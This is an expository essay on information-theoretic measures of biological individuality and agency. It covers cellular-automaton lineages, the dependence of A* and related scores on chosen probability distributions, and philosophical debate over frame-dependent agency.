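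Knowing which cells can affect which others isn't enough to identify individuals, either. Suppose each cell holds eight bits, and a pattern of 100 cells moves one cell to the right at each step. One rule moves the pattern intact. Another also reduces each cell to a single bit, which is 1 if the cell contained an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the pattern contains only cells that this reduction leaves unchanged, the runs are identical, and the same cells can affect the same later cells under both rules. But the second rule preserves only 100 bits of an 800-bit perturbation and loses the other 700. The moving pattern is therefore a lineage under the first rule but not under the second, unless the threshold is about 700 bits or more.

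Doubrovinski's "single run" therefore means a run together with its rule, but a biologist who has watched one ant colony has only the run.

Continuity, unlike transmission, depends on the particular object in the run. If the starting pattern is simple, a short program can compute everything that follows, so a sequence of windows can drift off into empty space while losing almost no information. If the pattern is instead an incompressible square of 100 by 100 two-state cells, a sequence that may lose only 100 bits per step needs roughly 100 steps to get from the square to empty space. An average over random patterns can't capture this difference, because nearly all random patterns are incompressible and the simple ones have almost no weight.

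Transmission and separation, by contrast, have close Shannon counterparts. With the surroundings fixed, each perturbation produces one response. If 1,024 perturbations produce the same response, you need about 10 more bits to identify which one occurred. So $K(\delta\mid z,v^\delta)$ is about the logarithm of the number of perturbations that share a response. If all perturbations are equally likely, its average equals the Shannon entropy of $\delta$ given the response, up to a constant. Doubrovinski describes this part of the theory as a pointwise version of Ay and Polani's information flow. For a given target window, you can check transmission and separation by counting perturbations instead of searching for shortest programs.

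### A square that splits into four

Under the parity rule, a cell on a square grid is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. If a single cell is on at the start, its four neighbours are on after one step. The centre then has four neighbours on and each diagonal cell has two, so these cells are off after the second step, and only the four cells two places from the centre in each direction are on. At steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, again only four cells are on, at distances 4, 8, 16 and so on from the centre.

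The run from any starting pattern is the sum of the runs from each of its "on" cells alone, with two "ons" cancelling. A square pattern of side $q$ therefore reappears as four exact copies whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least $q$. The copies lie north, south, east and west of the original position, at a distance equal to the number of steps.

At other times, the four windows that move outward at one cell per step contain scrambled versions of the parent, but each still determines it. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so only a straight path from the parent can reach the easternmost column of the window moving east. That column is therefore an exact copy of the parent's easternmost column. The next column is the parent's next column mixed with the one you already know, so you can subtract the known part and continue westward. The same method works for the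 other three windows, so each of the four forms a lineage with a small constant overhead.

From step $q$ onward, the four lineages are separated, because a change to one can't reach the others. For a parent of side 8, the northern window always stays at least two cells beyond the reach of a change made to the eastern window at step 8.

The parent is therefore one individual at the start and four from step $q$ onward. Doubrovinski proves this for every threshold from a constant up to about $q^2$ bits, which is nearly 10,000 bits for a square of side 100. Above that, a program could list the perturbation, so anything would transmit to anything. Doubrovinski treats the width of this range as a degree of individuality.

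The range can be empty for small patterns. If the constants at both ends of the range were each 432 bits, the number Chaitin needed to join two LISP programs, the square would need a side of at least 30.

This theorem counts four lineages that the proof picks out in advance. A second theorem starts from the parent alone and shows that, at steps that are large enough powers of two, every descendant window meets exactly one of the four moving windows and lies mostly inside it. Doubrovinski conjectures, but has not proved, that the definitions also find exactly four individuals at the times in between. A parent of side 4 shows why those times are harder. It has sixteen exact copies at step 12 but only four at step 16, and the other twelve were too far back for any lineage to carry them to one of the four.

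The theorem holds for every parent, including a blank one, so any empty square on the grid splits into four individuals over the same range of thresholds as the most intricate pattern. Autonomy doesn't exclude the blank square, because under the parity rule autonomy depends on the window's shape, not its contents. For a square of side 4, perturbing a ring one cell wide has no effect on the eastern window at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but contributes 12 bits at step 9. These figures are the same everywhere on the grid and in every run.

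The parity rule copies any pattern, so the rule does the copying, not the parent. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish such copying from self-reproduction. When an object reproduces itself, its offspring inherit changes to its code but not to its machinery, which they rebuild from the code. Removing the machinery must also stop the copying of the code. Here too, Doubrovinski proves that no criterion based on the run alone can make the distinction.

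### The ensemble of perturbations

Doubrovinski correctly lists as an advantage that the theory needs no distribution over histories or environments, which removes the main difficulty with $A^*$ for a single object. A frozen cell in a known state has an $A^*$ of 0, but in the theory it transmits its full 1 bit because both of its possible settings persist.

The definition still assumes a probability distribution, because "at least 3/4 of all perturbations" gives every possible content of the window equal weight. Integrated information theory makes the same assumption, and the objection to both is that most of the states they count never occur. Suppose a cell's membrane consists of 100 two-state units, and the cell can repair damage to any ten of them. Fewer than 2 in $10^{17}$ of the possible perturbations of the membrane change ten or fewer units, so almost all the perturbations the definition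 counts would destroy the cell.

A related measure also depends on the assumed probability model. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) studies one-dimensional automata by setting a single cell to 0 and then to 1. With the surroundings fixed, another cell either responds or doesn't, so the information is either 1 bit or 0, and you can calculate it without a table of probabilities. The 1 bit assumes that both settings are equally likely, and the average over surroundings depends on which ones you sample. Doubrovinski avoids the sampling by using the actual surroundings, so the result holds only for those surroundings.

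The modeller also decides what the cells are and which of them someone can set independently. Doubrovinski proves that computably relabelling the cells or their states changes the thresholds by at most a constant, apart from small changes in which windows count as near the smallest size. The proof doesn't cover recodings that merge several cells into one. Doubrovinski acknowledges that information does not determine which sets of states can be set independently, and that this is "part of what is given".

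Doubrovinski has no example of a rule under which autonomy picks out a region enclosed by a membrane, and explains why two simple attempts fail. If the membrane consists of cells in a special state, almost every perturbation of the window opens the membrane. If the rule itself contains the membrane, as cells that never change or influence anything, then the boundary follows from the list of which cells affect which, without any measure of information. A useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself.

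But repair conflicts with integrity, because it erases the perturbation. If a membrane holding 1,000 bits always returns to the same state, the later window contains no information about those 1,000 bits. The threshold must then be at least about 1,000, and the interior must hold much more than that for the verdict to be meaningful. The same problem arises for any organism that maintains itself by undoing changes.

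The theory also covers only deterministic automata and has no rule for choosing $k$. Doubrovinski lists surroundings that supply new information, such as randomly placed building blocks, as an open problem.

### Emergence for one observer or for all

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, examine how far a similar judgement, whether a system shows emergence, depends on the observer. Emergence here is behaviour that an observer can't derive from a system's parts or its past. Their observer is a computer with a finite set of axioms. The observer and the system disturb each other during an observation, and the observer needs enough information to reconstruct the system's recent states, including the effect of the disturbance.

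Behaviour is emergent for this observer if computing it takes more additional information than a fixed allowance. The allowance covers the choice of programming language, errors of observation and the processing of what the observer knows, so these don't affect whether the behaviour counts as emergent. However, the result does depend on the observer's axioms. If the information an observer lacks is finite, a second observer can add it as new axioms, and the behaviour is no longer emergent for the second observer. Abrahão and Zenil call this observer-dependent emergence.

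Some systems eventually produce more algorithmic information than any such observer can account for. In a model of evolution that Chaitin proposed, random mutations change a program, and a mutant replaces its predecessor if it is fitter. After $t$ mutations, the output is expected to contain at least on the order of $\sqrt[3]{t}$ bits of algorithmic information. An observer with fixed axioms gains only about $\log_2 t$ bits from knowing how many mutations have occurred. Ignoring constants, after a billion mutations the output is expected to contain at least about 1,000 bits, while the observer has gained about 30, and an observer who starts with a million bits of axioms can keep up until about $10^{18}$ mutations. Abrahão and Zenil prove that, with a probability approaching 1, the behaviour eventually becomes emergent for every observer. They call this asymptotically observer-independent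 emergence, and they prove a similar result for the average member of a growing network of programs that exchange information.

The independence holds only in the long run, so for any finite record there is an observer to whom nothing in it is emergent. It also excludes observers with infinitely many bits of axioms, who could compute both models. The theorem does not apply to the parity rule, because a run of that rule never contains more information than the parent, the rule and the number of steps combined.

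Doubrovinski's continuity condition also depends on what someone knows. It uses the number of bits needed to describe a step to someone who knows the rule and the times, but not the starting pattern. Someone who also knows the starting pattern can compute the whole run, so every step between easily described windows takes few bits to describe and continuity excludes almost nothing. Transmission and separation don't weaken in this way, because the starting pattern contains no information about a perturbation chosen at random and applied from outside.

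## Testing how much of a verdict comes from the observer

The same cell, colony or AI model can get several scores, so anyone who relies on one score needs to know how much it depends on the probabilities the observer supplied. Repeating the calculation with other probabilities tests this directly.

### Repeating the calculation

1. State what the probabilities stand for: frequencies among other systems, frequencies in this system's own past, physical chances, or somebody's beliefs.
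2. List every distribution that fits this reading and that a reasonable critic might use.
3. Compute organismal individuality ($A^*$), colonial individuality ($A$), environmental determination ($nC$) and non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) under each one.
4. Report the lowest and highest value of each measure, with the distributions that produce them.
5. Report which rankings and yes-or-no findings hold for the whole list, and name the distributions that overturn the others.

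Finish the list before you see any scores, or you will be tempted to drop the distributions that give awkward ones.

Suppose each bacterium in a flask has two genetic switches, and its environment is the presence or absence of sugar, which varies at random from step to step. The slow switch, described earlier, turns on with probability 0.001 and off with probability 0.009 at each step, whether or not sugar is present. The fast switch flips in either direction with probability 0.02 at each step without sugar and 0.10 with it.

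| Distribution | $A^*$, slow | $A^*$, fast | $nC$, slow | $nC$, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of cells, sugar half the time | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Counts of cells, sugar 5% of the time | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.006 |
| No information, all states equally likely | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.022 |
| One cell with both switches known to be on, sugar half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

$A^*$ ranges from 0 to 0.96 bits for the slow switch and from 0 to 0.84 bits for the fast switch. The fast switch scores higher in the first two rows, lower in the third and the same in the fourth, so the ranking changes from row to row. A yes-or-no verdict with a threshold of half a bit also changes, since the slow switch passes in one row and the fast switch in three. But $nC$ is zero for the slow switch and positive for the fast switch in every row.

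Which rows belong in the table depends on how we interpret probability. A microbiologist who takes probabilities to be frequencies among the cells of a flask would delete the last two rows. The fast switch then has the higher $A^*$ in every remaining row, even if nobody knows how often sugar is present.

When a probability is known only to lie in some range, checking just the ends of the range can miss a higher value of $A^*$ in the middle. If somewhere between 10 and 90 percent of a set of frozen units are on, $A^*$ is 0.47 bits at both ends of the range but 1 bit in the middle.

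A comparison of two systems should use the same rule for choosing the distribution, the time step and the level of detail in both. The tests in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a paper on identifying agents, depend on what counts as outside the agent, which states count as the same object, how far ahead to look and how the object maintains itself, so the paper compares only systems for which these choices match.

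A range of scores can have two causes. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, give two reasons for using a set of distributions. There may be one right distribution that you know only roughly, or nothing may single out one distribution. The first two rows differ for the first reason, so measuring the sugar would remove the difference. The choice between counting the whole flask and counting only the film on its glass is an example of the second, so more counting would not settle it.

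More evidence can even widen a range. An example from Nielsen and Stewart fits the staircase lamp, which is lit when its two switches agree. One observer gives a probability of 0.1 that the first switch is up, and another gives 0.9. A fair coin sets the second switch, so both give a probability of one half that the lamp is lit. When they see that the second switch is up, their probabilities that it is lit become 0.1 and 0.9. They would end up just as far apart if the second switch were down.

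### Findings that hold for every distribution

The steadiness of $nC$ in the table follows from its formula. The distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next state is $D[p\,\|\,q]=\sum p\log_2(p/q)$, which is never negative and is zero only if they are the same. Then

$$nC=\sum_{s,e}P(s,e)\,D\big[\varphi(e,s;\cdot)\,\big\|\,\bar\varphi(s;\cdot)\big]$$

where $\varphi(e,s;\cdot)$ gives the probabilities of the next state when you know both present states, and $\bar\varphi(s;\cdot)$ is its average over the environment when you know only the system's.

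No term in this sum is negative, so if every combination of $s$ and $e$ has positive probability, the sum is zero only when every distance is zero. $nC$ is therefore zero exactly when the mechanism $\varphi$ gives the same result for every environment state. For $A$, the average over the system's states given the environment's state replaces $\bar\varphi(s;\cdot)$, and the same argument shows that $A$ is zero exactly when $\varphi$ does not depend on the system's own state. Both results hold whatever the positive probabilities are.

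The condition matters only when a score is zero. If a mechanism ignores the environment, $nC$ is zero under every distribution, so a positive $nC$ under even one distribution proves that the mechanism responds to the environment. A zero score doesn't show how a mechanism would behave in combinations that never occur. For example, each of the welded switches with signs showing their positions keeps its own state, but $A$ is 0 because a switch that is up never has a sign reading "down". An experimenter can meet the condition by setting every combination at least some of the time.

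$A^*$ has no such guarantee, and it can be too low or too high even when every combination occurs. The XOR unit that its environment flips half the time has an $A^*$ of 0, although its own state always matters. The copying unit in an environment with memory has an $A^*$ of 0.705, although its mechanism ignores its own state. NTIC has no such guarantee either, since it is $A^*$ minus $A$.

You can also put a lower limit on the size of $nC$. Take a system and an environment with two states each, and suppose every combination has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Let $d_s$ be the information that the environment gives about the next state when the system is in state $s$ and both environment states are equally likely. Then

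$$nC\ge 2\varepsilon\,(d_0+d_1)$$

This holds because $\bar\varphi$ is the reference distribution that makes the sum for $nC$ smallest, so lowering every weight to $\varepsilon$ cannot raise the sum. For the copying unit, $d_0$ and $d_1$ are both 0.870. If each combination occurs at least once in a hundred steps on average, $nC$ is at least 0.035 bits. If all four are equally likely, the lower bound is 0.870, which equals the exact score. The same formula applies to $A$ with the roles of system and environment exchanged.

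These results apply to true scores, so a score estimated from a record still needs a significance test. They also assume a correctly specified mechanism, so the system's state must include all of its memory.

### When observers come to agree

Observers who start with different beliefs may end up with nearly the same ones after watching the same system. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a condition under which this must happen, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* works through the proof with examples. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two observers' probabilities for the whole infinite history. After $n$ shared observations, let $d_n$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If $P$ gives positive probability to every event that $Q$ does, then under $Q$, $d_n$ shrinks to zero with probability one. If the condition also holds in the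 other direction, both observers expect their predictions to converge.

The proof follows the ratio $Z_n$ of the probability that $Q$ gave to the record so far to the probability that $P$ gave it. Under the condition, $Z_n$ settles at a positive finite value $Z_\infty$ on almost every history that $Q$ considers possible. New evidence then no longer favours either observer, which can happen only if they are predicting nearly the same things. The expected disagreement is exactly

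$$\mathbb E_Q[d_n]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P\big[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\,\big]$$

For systems with finitely many states, the measures change continuously with the probabilities, so two observers whose forecasts merge will also agree on the $A^*$ of the coming steps. For a coin from the drawer of two kinds, they will agree on a score of 0, because they learn its bias from the tosses. Someone who wants to describe the whole drawer can make all the same forecasts and still correctly report 0.32 bits. The theorem resolves differences of belief about one history, but observers can still disagree about which ensemble to score.

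Agreement can also take a very long time. QuantEcon gives the example of a skeptic who starts with one imaginary head and eight imaginary tails, and an optimist who starts with eight imaginary heads and one imaginary tail. They watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but their probabilities for some long-run events, such as the coin's bias being above a certain value, still differ by 0.23. For a coin like this, this second gap is about $5.85/\sqrt n$ after $n$ tosses, so bringing it down to 0.01 takes roughly 340,000 tosses, a longer record than most biologists have.

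Merging fails if the observers rule out each other's possibilities. If one is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75, neither ever learns anything, and $d_n$ stays at 1 however many tosses they see. Two modellers who each assume a different fixed flip rate for the same unit have the same problem, which they can avoid by spreading their beliefs over a common range of rates. Nielsen and Stewart also study a weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, under which a rational observer can be sure only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize.

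Observers can also agree and still be wrong. QuantEcon describes a learner who believes that all the data come from one of two sources, when they come from a mixture of both. This learner's forecasts stay wrong forever, and a second learner with the same belief would agree with them.

### Relative to a frame

Whether individuality is partly subjective depends on whether these remaining choices determine which individuals exist or only which ones an observer detects. Krakauer and colleagues take a realist view, on which even visitors to another planet could find its individuals. They compare their measures to filters, some of which show a coordinated pattern while others show nothing, much as an infrared camera shows patterns that the eye can't see. On this view, the pattern exists regardless of which filter the observer chooses.

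An infrared camera needs only the object, though, while $A^*$ also needs a probability distribution. The best realist answer is their suggestion that natural selection separates individuals from their surroundings, and may be able to "see" individuals that scientists miss. Selection acts on actual populations, which favours using the frequencies found in them. But a whirlwind has no heredity, so this answer supplies no distribution for it.

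Abel and colleagues take the opposite side in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Building on a definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), they argue that whether a system meets each of four conditions for being an agent depends on a choice the observer makes. They call this set of four choices a reference frame.

- **Individuality** requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick can count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it. You can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and random-number generator, or around the last few layers only. Quantities such as the best available policy change with the boundary.
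- **Being the source of one's actions** depends on which variables you include in a causal model. The movement of a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over originates outside the wall, while a bird's wingbeat seems to originate in the bird.
- **Having a goal** is too easy without a further rule. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
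- **Adapting** depends on which changes in behaviour count.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. It is persuasive for three of the four conditions. It is weaker for individuality, which they acknowledge may differ from the others. Moving the boundary changes which system is being described, so naturally the description changes too. The measures support a better argument than the one they use, because the $A^*$ of the same switch, with its boundary fixed, still goes from 0 to 0.96 bits as the distribution changes.

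Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but a choice need not be arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Nobody can state the speed without a frame, yet both speeds are facts that anyone can check. Similarly, the slow switch's 0.45 bits relative to the flask is a fact about the switch and the flask, and anyone who reports 0.96 for the same flask is wrong.

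The comparison between choosing a distribution and choosing a physical frame is limited in two ways. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another by addition, but converting one $A^*$ into another requires knowing the mechanism. The choice of distribution is also less free, because a question about a flask gives good reason to count the cells in it, whereas no frame is better than another for measuring speed.

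### Replies and middle positions

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) explicitly reject frame-dependence in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that agency could no longer be an objective feature. Abel and colleagues accept this consequence, and the objection doesn't show that their argument fails.

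Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information. A Class I system only reacts, a Class II system has memory but fixed rules, and a Class III system changes its own rules as a result of its activity. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents. This test also depends on the description. A neural network is in Class III if you count its weights as rules, because training changes them, but in Class II if you count the weights as part of its state, because its rules are then fixed. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II.

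*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also criticizes accounts that rest on an observer's stance, and prefers theories in which the agent itself initiates its actions. A regress argument supports the same side. If a bacterium is an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then someone else must draw a line around the observer. This is a good objection to making individuality depend on someone drawing a line. It doesn't affect the claim that a score is relative to a distribution, because a distribution can be written down and used without belonging to anyone.

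*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a conclusion close to that of Abel and colleagues about goals. It examines a measure that counts a mouse as seeking cheese if that assumption predicts its moves well. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole. Whether this mouse has a goal then depends on how you model its choices. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That fit is still a fact of the relative kind, since two people who test the same model on the same mouse should get the same result.

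Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) takes a middle position. It proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, a unit that stays on for 100 steps forms a real pattern, because a code can shorten the record from 100 bits to about 7. An observer needs a suitable code to see the pattern, but the existence of such a code doesn't depend on the observer. Overlapping patterns can all be real, so an ant and its colony can both qualify.

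*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a stricter version for groups. It treats a group as one agent if a simpler model, with the group as a single decision-maker, correctly represents the causal relations in the detailed model and predicts what the group does. Its example is a learning program in which a critic tries to predict the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Together they behave like one agent that aims at the reward, although neither part does so itself.

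This approach also excludes a rock whose supposed goal is to look like a rock. Anything can count as pursuing a goal that every action satisfies equally well, but such a goal doesn't help predict behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when something else in the model changes. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fails this test whatever goal you give it.

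*a phylogeny of agents*, a forum post, accepts the conclusion of Abel and colleagues but denies that frames are arbitrary preferences. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which scent trails act as prices, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as an information processor. The post argues that each field developed its description because the description solved that field's prediction problems. That history does support each description, but only for the predictions it has got right. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* similarly denies that its dependence on chosen descriptions is "an arbitrary observer effect", since the choices are part of specifying what it measures.

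Definitions can be tested too. Doubrovinski holds that a definition of individuality is justified by the cases it gets right and by its properties. For example, two exact copies that can't affect each other should count as two individuals. If a measure fails on clear cases like this, that is a reason to change it, whichever side you take on realism.

### What a practitioner may assert

The relative facts are open to everyone in this debate, so the wording of a claim can follow from the calculations.

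| Result of the calculations | What to assert | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no finding holds whenever every combination of states occurs | The finding, as a claim about the mechanism | "The fast switch responds to sugar, and the slow one doesn't." |
| A finding holds for every distribution on the list | The finding, with the list | "Counting cells, with sugar present 5 to 50 percent of the time, the fast switch has the higher $A^*$." |
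| Scores differ, but the question picks out one distribution | The score, with that distribution | "Across the cells of this flask, the slow switch has an $A^*$ of 0.45 bits." |
| Scores differ, and nothing picks out one distribution | The range, without a ranking | "The slow switch's $A^*$ is between 0 and 0.96 bits." |

If the probabilities are beliefs, the sentence should also state whose information they represent, for example "for an observer who knows only that the switch has two positions".

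The first row permits the strongest wording, but a positive $A$ shows only that a system's own state affects its next one. That is little evidence of individuality, since it is also true of a rock and of every switch in the flask. Concluding that "this colony is an individual" also requires a threshold, and Krakauer and colleagues define individuality as a matter of degree, with no fixed threshold. Someone who needs a yes or a no could write, "Compared with the other nests in this meadow, and counting anything above half the maximum $A^*$ as an individual, this colony is one." A critic can then recalculate with another meadow or another threshold.
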